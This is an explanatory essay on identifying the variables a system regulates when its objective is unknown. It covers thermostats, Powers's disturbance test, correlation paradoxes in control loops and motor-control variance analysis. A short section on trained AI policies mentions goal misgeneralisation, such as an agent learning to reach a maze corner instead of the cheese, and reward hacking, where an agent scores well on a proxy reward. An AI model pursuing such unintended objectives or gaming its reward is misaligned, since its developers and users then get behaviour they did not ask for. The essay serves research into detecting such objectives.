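# Finding the variables a system steers toward when its objective is unknown

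## What does it mean for a system to steer toward a variable?

A thermostat switches a heater on when a room is colder than a chosen temperature and off when the room is warm enough. An observer who doesn't know what a thermostat is for would see a sealed box on a wall, a heater that turns on and off, and a room with many measurable properties, such as temperature, humidity, brightness and noise. The temperature hardly changes, but neither does the height of the ceiling, so steadiness alone is weak evidence that the box controls something. The observer can learn more by interfering. Opening a window in winter should cool the room by several degrees. If the room cools much less than that, and the heater runs longer while the window is open, the observer has good reason to think that the box acts on temperature. If the observer darkens the room by drawing the curtains and the box does nothing,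 the observer can rule out brightness.

The general problem is to find the variables that a system acts to bring to some value or keep near it, when an observer can watch or disturb the system but does not know its objective. Physiologists faced this problem with animals, and psychologists with people. It now arises with AI systems too, because they acquire their behaviour through training and may come to pursue outcomes that nobody wrote down.

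### The parts of a feedback loop

The thermostat, the heater and the room form a feedback loop, in which the device senses a variable and acts on it according to what it senses. The loop keeps this controlled variable near a value called the set point. A disturbance is an outside influence, such as the open window, that would move the variable if nothing opposed it. A controlled variable is typically a function of several physical quantities. Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* gives the example of Romeo, who controls his distance from Juliet, which depends on where both of them stand. An observer who recorded only Romeo's position would see him wander and find nothing steady.

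Loops differ in how firmly they hold a variable, and loop gain measures the difference. The control theorist Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, derived its effect from two equations. One gives the system's output as a function of its input. The other gives the input as the sum of two contributions, one from the system's own output and one from the disturbance. Solving them together yields

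deviation of the input = effect of the disturbance ÷ (1 − loop gain)

where the deviation is the distance from the value that the input has when no disturbance acts. The loop gain is the product of two sensitivities: how much the output changes per unit of input, and how much the input changes per unit of output. It is negative when the system opposes the disturbance. Take a heater whose power rises in proportion to the shortfall in temperature, and a window that would cool the room by 6 degrees if the heater did not respond. With a loop gain of zero the room cools by the full 6 degrees. With a gain of −5 it cools by 1 degree, and with −30 by about 0.2. Powers's experiments had people move a bar of light on a screen with a control stick while a computer disturbed it, and the gain was typically at least 30 in size, so that only about 3 per cent of the disturbance got through.

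A control loop controls the quantity it senses, which may differ from the quantity its owner cares about. A thermostat beside a warm lamp keeps its own sensor at 20 degrees while the rest of the room goes cold. A thermostat's set point is on a dial, but an observer can't expect every system to have such a separate part. Powers argued that in an organism, internal processes fix the set point, and an outsider sees it only indirectly, as a preferred state of the input. Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, go further and treat the set point in physiology as a hypothetical construct that observers infer from the value an animal defends.

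The value a system defends can change. An animal with an infection defends a higher body temperature than usual, so an observer who sees a temperature rise has to decide whether a disturbance pushed it up or the set point shifted. Ramsay and Woods distinguish the two by the direction of the animal's responses. A person in a hot room sweats, which opposes the rise, while a person developing a fever shivers, which adds to it.

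Ramsay and Woods also show how easily one can mistake a means for the controlled variable. Rats readily change the timing, size and number of their meals when the environment requires it, but keep a stable body weight. The controlled variable is therefore more likely to be body fat, or something closely correlated with it, and eating is one of the actions that maintain it. People nevertheless commonly speak of the body as regulating food intake.

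### A thermostat and a ball in a bowl

A ball at the bottom of a bowl also returns after a push, as does a pendulum. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby remarked in *Design for a Brain* (1952) that a medieval scientist would have said the pendulum seeks the centre, and he was content to call any stable system goal-seeking in this sense. That definition is too broad for finding objectives, since almost anything with an equilibrium would qualify.

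The ball is passively stable. The slope of the bowl forces it back directly, using energy from the push itself, and nothing measures its position. In the thermostat, a measurement of temperature controls a separate supply of energy. Ramsay and Woods accordingly distinguish regulation from a passive steady state by whether the system detects or anticipates deviations and responds to counter them.

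An observer can detect some of this from outside. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) points out that passive buffering needs no energy or information but cannot hold a system away from equilibrium. Fur slows heat loss, for example, but cannot by itself keep a mammal warmer than its surroundings. A variable that stays far from equilibrium therefore points to an active process, though not necessarily to control, since a heater jammed on full also keeps a room warmer than the street. Opening a window reveals that the jammed heater is not controlling the temperature, because its output stays the same while the room cools. The thermostat, unlike the ball, also has a sensor that the observer can block. If the observer wraps it in thick insulation, the corrections come late or stop, even though nobody has touched the heater.

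Philosophers have found it harder to distinguish goal-directed systems from systems that merely settle into equilibrium, a difficulty Bedau calls the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. The traditional behavioural signs of a goal are persistence (the system compensates when something deflects it) and plasticity (it can reach the same state from different starting points), and a marble in a bowl shows both. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. If that means at least two independent restoring forces, Bedau offers the counterexample of a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it. Gravity and magnetism restore it independently, but it is no more goal-directed than it was without the magnet. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated wrongly excludes the kidneys and muscles that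 together keep water at about 90 per cent of mammalian blood, because they respond to the blood but not to each other.

Bedau's own answer is that the marble's return to the bottom is of no value to anything. On his account, the same marble and bowl would be part of a goal-directed system if they served as an animal's organ of balance. This may be right as an account of purpose, but it offers little help with an unfamiliar system, where benefit is probably harder to establish than sensing. It also separates purpose from control, since a thermostat regulates temperature just as well in an abandoned house as in an occupied one. The repairs that Bedau rejects concern the number, independence and complexity of the forces, and none of them requires that a measurement drive the correction. These counterexamples therefore don't refute the sensing criterion, though it leaves open what counts as measuring,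 which may be far from obvious inside a neural network.

### Where the ideas came from

The physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the word homeostasis in 1926 for the body's active maintenance of its internal conditions. He took the prefix from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same", and gave ranges instead of single values. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) reports that body temperature normally varies between 36.3 and 37.3 °C over a day, and blood glucose between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. When glucose rises above its range, tissues take up the surplus and the liver and muscles store it as glycogen. When glucose falls below the range, the body converts glycogen back into glucose. Bechtel and Bich argue that the founders of cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in animals and machines, reduced homeostasis to negative feedback around a set point.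 A method that looks only for a set point can miss a variable that drifts freely within a range and is corrected only at the edges.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), is a founding text of cybernetics. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. It proposed to study any object, living or not, through its inputs and outputs alone. The paper called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as heading for some final condition, and teleological if the error, meaning the remaining distance from that condition, controls it. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism heads for a final condition, while a clock runs in an orderly way without heading for one.

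A disturbance is informative only if it arrives while the system can still respond. In one of the paper's examples, a snake strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog is likely to correct the movement once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues class the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. An observer who moved the frog in mid-strike would see no correction and might wrongly conclude that the snake had no target.

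Ashby asked which variables matter to an animal's survival, and proposed to find them by starting members of a species from many different states and observing what follows. Shortening a man's hair from 4 inches to 1 has trivial consequences, but a fall in systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury is quickly fatal. Ashby called variables like blood pressure, which are closely tied to survival and to one another, essential. He called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. A mechanism that does this can be identified objectively, because the variable stays within much narrower limits than it would if nothing opposed the disturbance.

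The definition also covers learned behaviour. A kitten may walk into a fire, or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat moves back when the fire flares and closer when it burns low, which keeps its skin temperature moderate. The cat has learned to control that variable, and an observer can establish this without knowing what changed in its brain.

### Policies and their training rewards

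Training can produce a similar change in an artificial agent. The agent acts by a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, often implemented as a neural network. In reinforcement learning, a training reward scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. The resulting policy scored well in the situations it met during training. The finished network can usually run without a reward signal, and what it pursues depends on how training adjusted it.

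A policy can have an emergent objective, an outcome it reliably pursues although nobody specified it. If the cheese in a training maze is always in the corner, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner earn the same score, so a policy may learn to go to the corner, as happened in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on a proxy reward but badly on the true one. Fixing the reward would address reward hacking but could still leave a policy with the wrong goal.

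Even a complete list of the rewards used in training may not be enough to determine what a policy pursues. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained on several goals in succession. The goals combined features such as colour and shape, and when two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the training stages could significantly change what the agent learned to value.

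Behaviour also underdetermines the objective. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action then does equally well. They add that one could say even a broken thermostat, whose output never changes, has the goal of producing that output. They conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's choices, including where to draw the system's boundary, which variables to consider and what counts as a meaningful goal. The argument is philosophical and has no formal proof. It does not make every description equally useful, since opening a window would soon show which thermostat responds to temperature. But an observer who never thought to measure temperature would miss the difference, and with a trained policy we have no list of the variables worth measuring.

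### Holding, influencing and obtaining

Asking what a system's objective is can mean asking what it holds steady, what it could influence, or what it would change its behavior to obtain. These questions have different answers for the thermostat. It holds the room's temperature steady. It could also influence humidity and the fuel bill, since running the heater dries the air and uses fuel, but it regulates neither. It would not change its behavior to keep the room warm. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the machine on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. A person who wanted warmth and knew of the change would leave the machine off. The thermostat controls temperature only when the machine it is wired to warms the room.

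Each question needs different evidence. To learn what a system holds steady, an observer can disturb it or, sometimes, use recordings. Measures of influence help show what it could affect. One such measure, empowerment, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to its later sensor readings. To learn what the system would act differently to obtain, the observer has to change how actions lead to outcomes, or compare what the system does with what it would do under various objectives. For example, a delivery robot might keep its battery above a third of its charge, be able to open every door in the building, and take another route if a different corridor led to the parcel's destination. An observer who tested only for what the robot holds steady would report the battery charge and miss the destination.

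## How can disturbing a system reveal what it controls?

The observer who opened a window to find out what a thermostat does was informally using what Powers named the test for the controlled variable. In an ordinary experiment, the experimenter changes one thing and looks for an effect on another, but in Powers's test the experimenter looks for an expected effect that doesn't appear.

*Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2014) uses an animation to show why the observer has to interfere. Three cars trail a sports car around a winding course. A control loop steers one of them by correcting its distance from the sports car, while the other two are only set to the same route and speed. An observer can't tell which car is controlled just by watching. When the viewer drags the sports car off its course with the mouse, the controlled car follows it and the other two stay on the original route.

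### The steps of the test

The most basic version of the test that Marken describes comes from the psychologist Philip Runkel. The experimenter guesses a variable, disturbs it, and measures the effect. If the effect matches what would be expected without control, the experimenter guesses again. A fuller version also checks that the system itself prevented the expected effect. *You Say You Had a Revolution* (Marken, 2009) suggests applying the test to a beaver, which may be building its dam to silence the noise of running water.

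1. Propose a variable, here the loudness of running water at the beaver's ears.
2. Predict how far a disturbance would move the variable if nothing opposed it. A loudspeaker playing the sound of a stream raises the noise by an amount that one can measure with no beaver present.
3. Apply the disturbance by switching on the loudspeaker near the beaver.
4. Compare the result with the prediction. If the noise rises by the predicted amount and stays there, the beaver is not controlling it. If the noise soon falls back, it remains a candidate.
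5. Look for the action that cancels the disturbance. The beaver might, for instance, pile material around the loudspeaker.
6. Block the sensing of the variable. A beaver with plugged ears should stop responding. If it goes on as before, it is sensing something else, perhaps vibration in the ground.
7. Revise the proposal if it failed, and otherwise try other disturbances until there is no good reason left to doubt it.

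According to Marken, nobody had run the test systematically on beavers, though observations suggest that noise may be one of several variables they control.

Some critics objected that an ordinary experiment would do just as well. On this view, if warming the air near a thermostat makes the furnace cut back, the device controls temperature. Marken replies that a device controlling something else, such as humidity, could give the same result. Warming air lowers its relative humidity, so a device that used the furnace to regulate humidity would also cut back the heat. The experimenter has to measure each candidate variable and find a disturbance that affects one but not the other. Adding a little mist at room temperature would distinguish them, since the humidity controller would turn the furnace up and the thermostat would hardly react.

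### The arithmetic of a loop

Let q be the variable, r its set point, d the amount by which the disturbance alone would move q, and o the contribution of the system's own output. In the simplest loop,

q = o + d

o = −G(q − r)

where G is the size of the loop gain, so that G = 19 corresponds to a loop gain of −19 in Powers's formula. Substituting the second equation into the first gives q = −Gq + Gr + d, and therefore

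q = (Gr + d) ÷ (1 + G)

If a system has a set point of 0 and a gain of 19, a disturbance of 10 moves the variable by 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, and the output moves by −19 × 0.5 = −9.5. An observer who expected the variable to move by 10 and saw it move by 0.5 can calculate the gain by dividing the expected movement by the observed one and subtracting 1.

The output moves nineteen times as far as the variable, which may be why onlookers so often notice the action and miss its purpose. The formula also shows that such a loop does not settle exactly at its set point. With r = 20 and no disturbance, q settles at 19. The value a system defends is therefore only an estimate of its set point, and a poor one when the gain is low.

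The size of the action can also mislead. Suppose each unit of output moves the variable by F units instead of one, so q = Fo + d. A strong loop keeps q close to r, so the output must be close to (r − d) ÷ F, as Marken derives. How strongly the system reacts to a given disturbance then depends on F, a property of the surroundings, rather than on the gain, and halving F doubles the reaction. Marken's example is a cyclist braking for a pedestrian. On a wet road each squeeze of the brakes slows the bicycle less, so the cyclist squeezes harder and seems more responsive, although only the road has changed. Powers used the term behavioural illusion for the mistake of treating such a relationship as a property of the organism.

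### Experiments with people

In Powers's tracking experiments, people used a handle to keep a bar or cursor on target against a disturbance they couldn't see. The handle's movements had a correlation of about −0.99 with the disturbance but close to zero with the cursor's movements, even though the cursor was the participants' only source of information about how to move the handle. Marken thinks this result should have influenced psychology more than it did. In 1980 he used the same disturbance on two trials to look for a subtler feature of the cursor's motion that might be causing the hand movements. The handle movements were nearly identical on both trials, but the cursor movements were not highly correlated.

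Marken later compared two explanations of one participant's tracking. The cursor's root-mean-square distance from the target was 10.6 pixels, about 1 per cent of the cursor's possible range. A regression that predicted the mouse's position from the cursor's explained 5 per cent of the variance, or 12 per cent with the best time delay, while a simulated control loop explained 99 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the loop, because the simulation received the disturbance as an input and could accumulate error over time, while the regression had only the cursor's position at a single moment. The mouse movements also nearly mirrored the disturbance, so any model that kept the cursor on target would have fitted well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the person controlled the cursor's position, but weaker evidence about how they did so.

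A disturbance can also reveal control in behaviour that looks like a simple response to a stimulus. In another of Marken's experiments, participants moved a cursor to an upper target when it turned blue and to a lower one when it turned yellow. The mouse had no influence on the colour, so the task looked like stimulus and response, and the regression and the control model each explained 91 per cent of the variance in mouse movements. Marken then added a disturbance that moved the cursor. The control model still explained 87 per cent of the variance, but the regression, which used only the colour as a predictor, explained just 47 per cent. The participants were evidently controlling the cursor's position, which could not be seen until the disturbance was added.

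The best-known demonstration of the test uses two rubber bands knotted together. Two people each hold one end above a surface marked with a dot. The demonstrator moves one end freely, while the other person has secretly agreed to keep the knot over the dot. Runkel (2003), in *Do it yourself*, describes how when one hand pulls back or circles left, the other does the same. If the bands are identical, the two hands are always equally far from the dot.

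In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) filmed the demonstration with pens in place of fingers, so that both people's movements left a trace on a whiteboard, and asked viewers what the second person had been told to do. None of the 102 visitors to a university open day gave the right answer. Many thought the person was drawing something, such as a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. Others thought the person was copying the demonstrator or doing the opposite. In an online sample of 203 people who had never seen the demonstration, 13 per cent were right.

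In a third study, Willett and colleagues asked some viewers to watch the knot and others to watch the pen. Five of the 40 assigned to the knot were right, as were four of the 39 assigned to the pen. The researchers conclude that inattention does not explain the errors. That conclusion may be too strong, because the viewers assigned to the knot rated how much time they spent looking at it at only 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

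To check what the second person was doing, Willett and colleagues simulated two control loops, one for the knot's horizontal distance from the dot and one for its vertical distance. The simulation's only input from the scene was the demonstrator's movements. Its pen movements correlated at 0.98 with the real ones and traced almost the same "kangaroo", though no part of the program specified a drawing. The fit improved when the set point was slightly to one side of the dot, which the researchers attributed to the volunteer's viewing angle.

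This shows that controlling the knot is enough to produce the drawing. The volunteer could still have been mirroring the demonstrator's hand, because with identical bands the two aims require the same movements. Making the demonstrator's band twice as stiff would distinguish them. A person holding the knot still would then have to move about twice as far as the demonstrator, while a person mirroring the hand would let the knot slide off the dot.

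Marken's *Degrees of Freedom in Behavior* (1991) extends the point to coordinated movement. People controlled a cursor in two dimensions, and Marken could make their hands move along particular one-dimensional paths by choosing the disturbances. Disturbing one dimension produced no response in the other unless the task linked them, and two independent feedback loops reproduced the behaviour accurately. This suggests that the paths were not built-in patterns of coordination, although they looked like them.

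Even a cooperative person who knows the instructions may control something other than what the instructions name. *Just Following Instructions* (Marken, 2017) presents an online display of a salmon-coloured disk surrounded by six grey ones. The user's task is to keep the central disk about a quarter of an inch across, using the mouse to counteract a computer that keeps changing its size. The grey disks stay the same size in the first part of a 45-second trial, then grow and shrink in the second.

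In Marken's example, the user controlled the size of the central disk nearly three times as accurately in the first part as in the second. In the second part, the central disk grew when its neighbours grew and shrank when they shrank. Marken infers that the user was controlling the relation between the central disk and the others all along, since distraction might reduce accuracy but would not make the errors follow the neighbours. When the neighbours are constant, holding that relation steady also holds the central disk's size steady. These results come from an illustrative run of a web demonstration, not a measured average, though anyone can repeat it.

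### Causes and effects without correlation

Kennaway (2013) showed in *When causation does not imply correlation* that control loops systematically produce missing correlations like the one between cursor and handle, and not only in tracking tasks. The simple loop above cannot produce this result, because with a constant set point the equation o = −G(q − r) makes the output and the variable perfectly negatively correlated, whatever the gain.

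Kennaway's first example is an integrating controller, whose output keeps changing for as long as there is an error, as when a driver presses the accelerator further and further until the car reaches the right speed. Here

do/dt = k(r − q)

q = o + d

where k sets how fast the output changes. With the set point at 0, the first equation becomes q = −(1/k) do/dt. Apart from a constant factor, then, the controlled variable is the rate of change of the output.

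Now take any signal x that varies for ever within fixed bounds, and average the product of x and its rate of change over a period from 0 to T. Since x·dx/dt is the derivative of x²/2, the average is

[x(T)² − x(0)²] ÷ 2T

The numerator is bounded while the denominator grows without limit, so the average tends to zero. The average rate of change, [x(T) − x(0)] ÷ T, tends to zero for the same reason. The covariance and correlation between x and its rate of change therefore also tend to zero, although for the correlation this requires that the signal does not gradually stop varying. Roughly speaking, a bounded signal rises through any given level as often as it falls through it.

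The output o and the controlled variable q are thus uncorrelated in the long run, although each directly causes the other. Because they are uncorrelated and the disturbance d equals q − o, the correlation between d and q equals the standard deviation of q divided by that of d, which is small whenever control is good. The correlation between d and o is then close to −1.

Kennaway simulated 1,000 seconds of such a loop with k = 100 and a disturbance that varied over about a second. The standard deviation of the disturbance was 23.2 times that of the error.

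| Pair of variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

The middle figure is 1 ÷ 23.2, as the derivation requires. Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in a run of this length. The strong correlation is therefore between variables with no direct link, while directly linked variables show almost no correlation.

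This matters for methods that infer causes from recordings, because many of them assume faithfulness, which means that two variables are uncorrelated only if the structure of the causal graph makes them so. Kennaway's slogan for this is "no causation without correlation". The usual defence of the assumption, that two causal influences would cancel exactly only by a freak coincidence, fails for a control loop because the loop's output cancels the disturbance. The near-zero correlations persist when the loop's parameters change or when more data is collected.

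Two of Kennaway's other simulations are closer to what a real investigator would face. In the first, the set point varied as much as the disturbance, and the output correlated at about 0.7 with the set point, 0.7 with the controlled variable and −0.7 with the disturbance. Its correlation with the error, the only quantity that directly drives it, was −0.002. In the second, the observer could measure all of the disturbance except a part that made up a tenth of its variance. The controlled variable was the sum of the output and the whole disturbance, but the sum of the output and the measured disturbance correlated with it at only 0.13, because the unmeasured part had a standard deviation of 0.318, much larger than the variable's own 0.046.

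Recordings can still help, however. In the noise-free integrating loop with a fixed set point, the controlled variable correlates perfectly with the rate of change of the output, so an analyst who calculated that rate would find the link. Kennaway accepts that fast measurements can reveal connections that simple correlation misses, but the speed is essential. For example, the current through a capacitor is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage, but if the voltage varies randomly and an analyst samples both at long intervals, no statistical measure will show any relation between them.

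Economists know a version of this problem as Friedman's thermostat, after Milton Friedman, who compared the US Federal Reserve to a thermostat in 2003. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature barely changes. A statistician who didn't know about the thermostat would find that fuel use is related to the outdoor temperature but almost unrelated to the indoor temperature, and might wrongly conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the house. Similarly, a central bank can keep inflation steady by adjusting the money supply to offset every change in people's demand for money. Money and inflation then look unrelated in the data, even though the money supply affects inflation.

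The simple proportional loop can also produce Friedman's problem when measurements are imperfect. If the gain is 19 and the weather alone would give the indoor temperature a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the loop reduces that to 0.5 degrees. If the thermometer's random errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the correlation between heating and measured temperature weakens from −1 to about −0.24. Its sign is also misleading, because more heating goes with slightly colder rooms.

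### Pushing a variable and clamping it

An experimenter can avoid these traps by interfering with the system, but only in the right way. In causal modelling, intervening on a variable usually means fixing its value and cutting it off from its ordinary causes. Doing this to a candidate variable would spoil Powers's test. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, uses the Watt governor, which regulated the speed of steam engines, to explain the problem. The engine spins a vertical spindle carrying two balls on hinged arms. The faster the spindle turns, the further the arms swing outward and upward, closing a valve to admit less steam. When a factory connects another loom, the engine slows, the arms drop and more steam flows.

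Suppose an experimenter holds the speed fixed by coupling the engine to a huge motor that turns at a constant rate. The governor's arms then stay at one angle and the valve doesn't move. Connecting another loom brings no extra steam, so the governor appears not to respond to the load. If the experimenter instead leaves the speed free to change, connecting the loom makes the speed dip, and the steam increases. Weinberger argues that this kind of control depends on the regulated variable being free to move, because its small movements drive the correction.

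The equations for the simple loop show the same thing. When the gain is 19, a push of size d changes the output by −0.95d. If the experimenter clamps q at a value c, the output stays at −G(c − r) whatever the disturbance. In an integrating controller with Kennaway's k of 100, clamping the variable just 0.1 below the set point makes the output climb by 10 units every second until it reaches a physical limit.

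According to Kennaway, an experimenter who tries to fix a controlled variable must either overpower the system, which puts it in a state unlike its normal operation, or fail and merely add another disturbance. For Powers's test, failure is the useful outcome. Once an experimenter suspects a control loop, clamping the variable at several values in turn shows how the output depends on it. But clamping can't show that the system keeps the variable steady, because the experimenter is doing that.

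Weinberger also corrects the common description of the governor as a device that keeps an engine's speed constant. Under a heavier load the engine settles at a slightly lower speed, because the arms admit more steam only when they hang lower, and they hang lower only when the engine turns more slowly. This drop corresponds to the leftover 0.5 in the simple loop. A car's cruise control removes this kind of error by also accumulating past errors, as Kennaway's integrating controller does. Weinberger therefore prefers to say that the governor matches the steam supply to the load, and argues that an integrating controller has a set point in a sense that the governor does not.

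Speed is a controlled variable in both cases, but an observer can tell the two controllers apart by applying a steady push and waiting. If the deviation disappears, the system is probably adding up its errors over time. If a small deviation persists, the system is probably responding only to the current error.

### Weak loops, moving set points and missing candidates

A strong loop is easy to detect, but a weak one may not be. A disturbance that would move the variable by 10 if unopposed moves it by 5 at a gain of 1 and by 8.3 at a gain of 0.2. If the experimenter's estimate of the unopposed effect could be wrong by a fifth, the weaker loop can't be distinguished from no loop at all. The experimenter can avoid this problem by measuring the unopposed effect instead of calculating it, applying the same disturbance again with the sensor blocked or the action disabled. With enough repetitions,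 even a small difference between the two conditions will show up.

A strong loop can also look weak if the disturbance is too fast. For the integrating controller, the fraction of an oscillating disturbance that gets through to the variable is

ω ÷ √(ω² + k²)

where ω is the frequency in radians per second. With k = 100, about a tenth gets through at ω = 10 and almost everything at ω = 1,000. Size matters too, since no thermostat can make up for a missing wall. Kennaway accordingly advises using disturbances of a size and speed that the system can handle, and in practice that means starting slow and gentle.

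A changing set point creates the opposite difficulty, because even a well-controlled variable then moves a lot. At a gain of 19, moving the set point by 10 moves the variable by 9.5, so anyone looking for a steady quantity would reject it. Looking for the disturbance's effect on the variable avoids this mistake. If the set point changes independently of the disturbance, a well-controlled variable will follow the set point and show little effect from the disturbance.

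Marken's "Mind Reading" program identifies which of three figures on a screen a person is deliberately steering. The person can use the mouse to steer the chosen figure along any path. The mouse moves all three figures, and a separate, slowly varying disturbance acts on each. The program continuously correlates each disturbance with the position of its own figure, using the latest 200 values. Because the person protects the chosen figure from its disturbance, the program picks the figure with a clearly lower correlation than the others. Marken also asked six people to identify the figure by watching, over 20 trials each. Four did no better than the one in three expected from guessing, and the other two were right about 65 per cent of the time. The experiment left out trials on which the program answered first.

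This reply fails when the disturbance itself changes the set point. A person may stop resisting because the effort has become too great, or because a higher-level aim now calls for a different value. In Marken's example, someone doesn't react to another person's coolness. They may not care about closeness, or they may want very little of it at the moment, in which case they would react to sudden warmth. One failure to resist is therefore not enough to reject a candidate variable, and an experimenter should disturb the variable in both directions.

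The most serious limit is that the test only works on candidate variables that somebody has proposed. For example, one hypothesis about how people and dogs catch flying objects was that the catcher runs so that the object traces a straight line across the visual field. Marken reports that Shaffer and colleagues tested this by throwing Frisbees, which swerve, for dogs to catch. The lines were not straight, and Marken takes this to rule out the hypothesis. That conclusion depends on the dogs having been able to keep the line straight, since a Frisbee that swerves faster than a dog can turn would bend the line even if the dog were trying to keep it straight.

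A later study had people chase toy helicopters on irregular paths and compared simulations of two other candidate variables. A model that controlled the velocity of the helicopter's image on the eye explained 93 per cent of the variance in the pursuers' movements, and one that controlled the image's acceleration explained 75 per cent. The velocity model fits better, but a candidate that nobody simulated might fit better still.

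A system that controls one quantity also steadies everything closely tied to it, which makes the controlled quantity even harder to identify. In a tracking task studied by Marken, the angle between a cursor and a target described the behaviour better than the vertical distance between them, which was the obvious candidate. The difference became apparent when Marken varied how far apart they were horizontally. The controlled variable also doesn't have to be a physical magnitude. In an experiment by Powers, people kept the name of a particular US president on a screen while a disturbance kept replacing it with the name of an earlier or later one. They had to remember the order of the presidents to correct it, and an observer who measured only the shapes and positions of the letters would have had trouble seeing what they were doing.

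If the system responds vigorously to a disturbance but the proposed variable still changes as much as predicted for an uncontrolled variable, the system may well be controlling another variable that the same disturbance affects. The experimenter can then list what else the disturbance would have changed and test those quantities one by one. Automated searches of recordings can add to the list, but only quantities that can be computed from the recorded data.

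## Can recordings alone show what is being regulated?

Sometimes an observer has recordings of a system but no way to disturb it. A hospital may hold years of blood pressure readings, but nobody would lower a patient's blood pressure just to see how the body responds. Natural variation can then replace deliberate disturbance. People never repeat a movement exactly, and the amounts of different proteins in a cell fluctuate all the time. If the system keeps some quantity steady, fluctuations in the parts that make it up should tend to cancel.

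Two methods look for this kind of cancellation. Uncontrolled manifold analysis comes from the study of movement and tests a variable that the analyst has already proposed. IRAS, a machine-learning algorithm, searches for the variable itself. Neither relies on a correlation between a system's action and the variable it controls, which Kennaway showed can vanish when control is good.

### Splitting the variation in two

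Suppose a person presses on two sensors, one with each index finger, and tries to keep the total force constant. If the left finger presses 2 newtons harder and the right finger 2 newtons more softly, the total stays the same. If both press half a newton harder, the total rises by 1 newton. The uncontrolled manifold is the set of all combinations that give the same total. A system that controls only the total doesn't need to correct movements within this set.

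Take four trials, and write each finger's deviation from its own average in newtons:

(2, −2), (−2, 2), (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5)

On a graph with one finger's force on each axis, the first two trials lie along the line on which the total is constant, and the last two lie along the line at right angles to it. The squared distance of the first trial from the average is 2² + 2² = 8, and that of the third is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Averaging over the four trials gives

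variance that leaves the total unchanged = (8 + 8 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 4

variance that alters the total = (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.25

The ratio of the two is 16. Analysts take a ratio well above 1 as evidence that the person stabilises the total, and a ratio near 1 as evidence that they don't. Most real trials deviate in both directions at once, so the analyst splits each deviation into two parts. For instance, (3, −1) is (2, −2) plus (1, 1).

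With more measurements, the two kinds of variation have different numbers of directions. In a task where five fingers produce a total force, such as the one in *Altered regularity and stability of multi-finger force production* (2026), the forces can vary in four independent ways without changing the total and in only one way that changes it. Analysts therefore usually compare the variance per direction. In arm movements, the position of the hand depends nonlinearly on the joint angles, so the analyst calculates how far a small change in each angle would move the hand and treats the relation as linear near the average posture.

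A steady total doesn't guarantee a high ratio. Suppose the four trials had been (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The total varies as much as before, but both variances are now 0.25 and the ratio is 1. The person may be holding each finger steady separately. *Stability of performance in a hierarchical system during isometric force production* (2025) tests this difference by giving people a target for each hand's force while hiding the total. Its hypothesis is that the total will vary little but the ratio will be close to 1. The ratio is therefore evidence of compensation between the parts, and an analyst who relied on it alone could miss a total that stays steady because each part does.

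An analyst can identify a controlled variable by comparing the ratios for several candidates. *Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* (Sternad, Park and colleagues, 2010) describes an early study of pistol shooting that compared the orientation of the barrel with the position of the arm's centre of mass. Relatively more of the variation in the joint angles left the barrel's orientation unchanged than left the centre of mass in place, so the researchers concluded that the orientation was more likely to be the controlled variable.

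### Standing still

Reimann and Schöner (2017), in *A multi-joint model of quiet, upright stance*, applied the method to recordings of ten people standing with their arms folded. Each person stood for five minutes at a time, three times with eyes open and three times with eyes closed. They calculated ankle, knee and hip angles from markers on the body, and cut the recordings into 240 half-minute episodes for each condition. Their main candidate was the forward and backward position of the body's centre of mass, which a person has to keep above the feet.

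The joint angles varied more in combinations that left the centre of mass in place than in combinations that moved it. Closing the eyes increased both kinds of variance (p < 0.001 for each). To find out how much of the difference between the two kinds came from joints compensating for one another, Reimann and Schöner randomly re-paired the recorded angles, which preserved each joint's variability but destroyed the coordination between joints. The difference shrank greatly, though a small part remained because some joints vary more than others.

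This pattern could still have a purely mechanical cause. The body is a chain of heavy segments, and movements that leave the centre of mass in place are easier to set off than movements that shift it. Reimann and Schöner therefore simulated a standing body with three joints under four control laws, running each 48 times. In the first, feedback about the head's movement acted only on the ankles, and stiffened muscles held the knees and hips. The second added separate feedback at each joint. Both produced the opposite of the human pattern, with more variation in the joint combinations that moved the centre of mass. Neither could keep the body upright with realistic delays in the nervous system, so these results came from simulations without the delays. The other two laws coordinated the joints, and both reproduced the human pattern.

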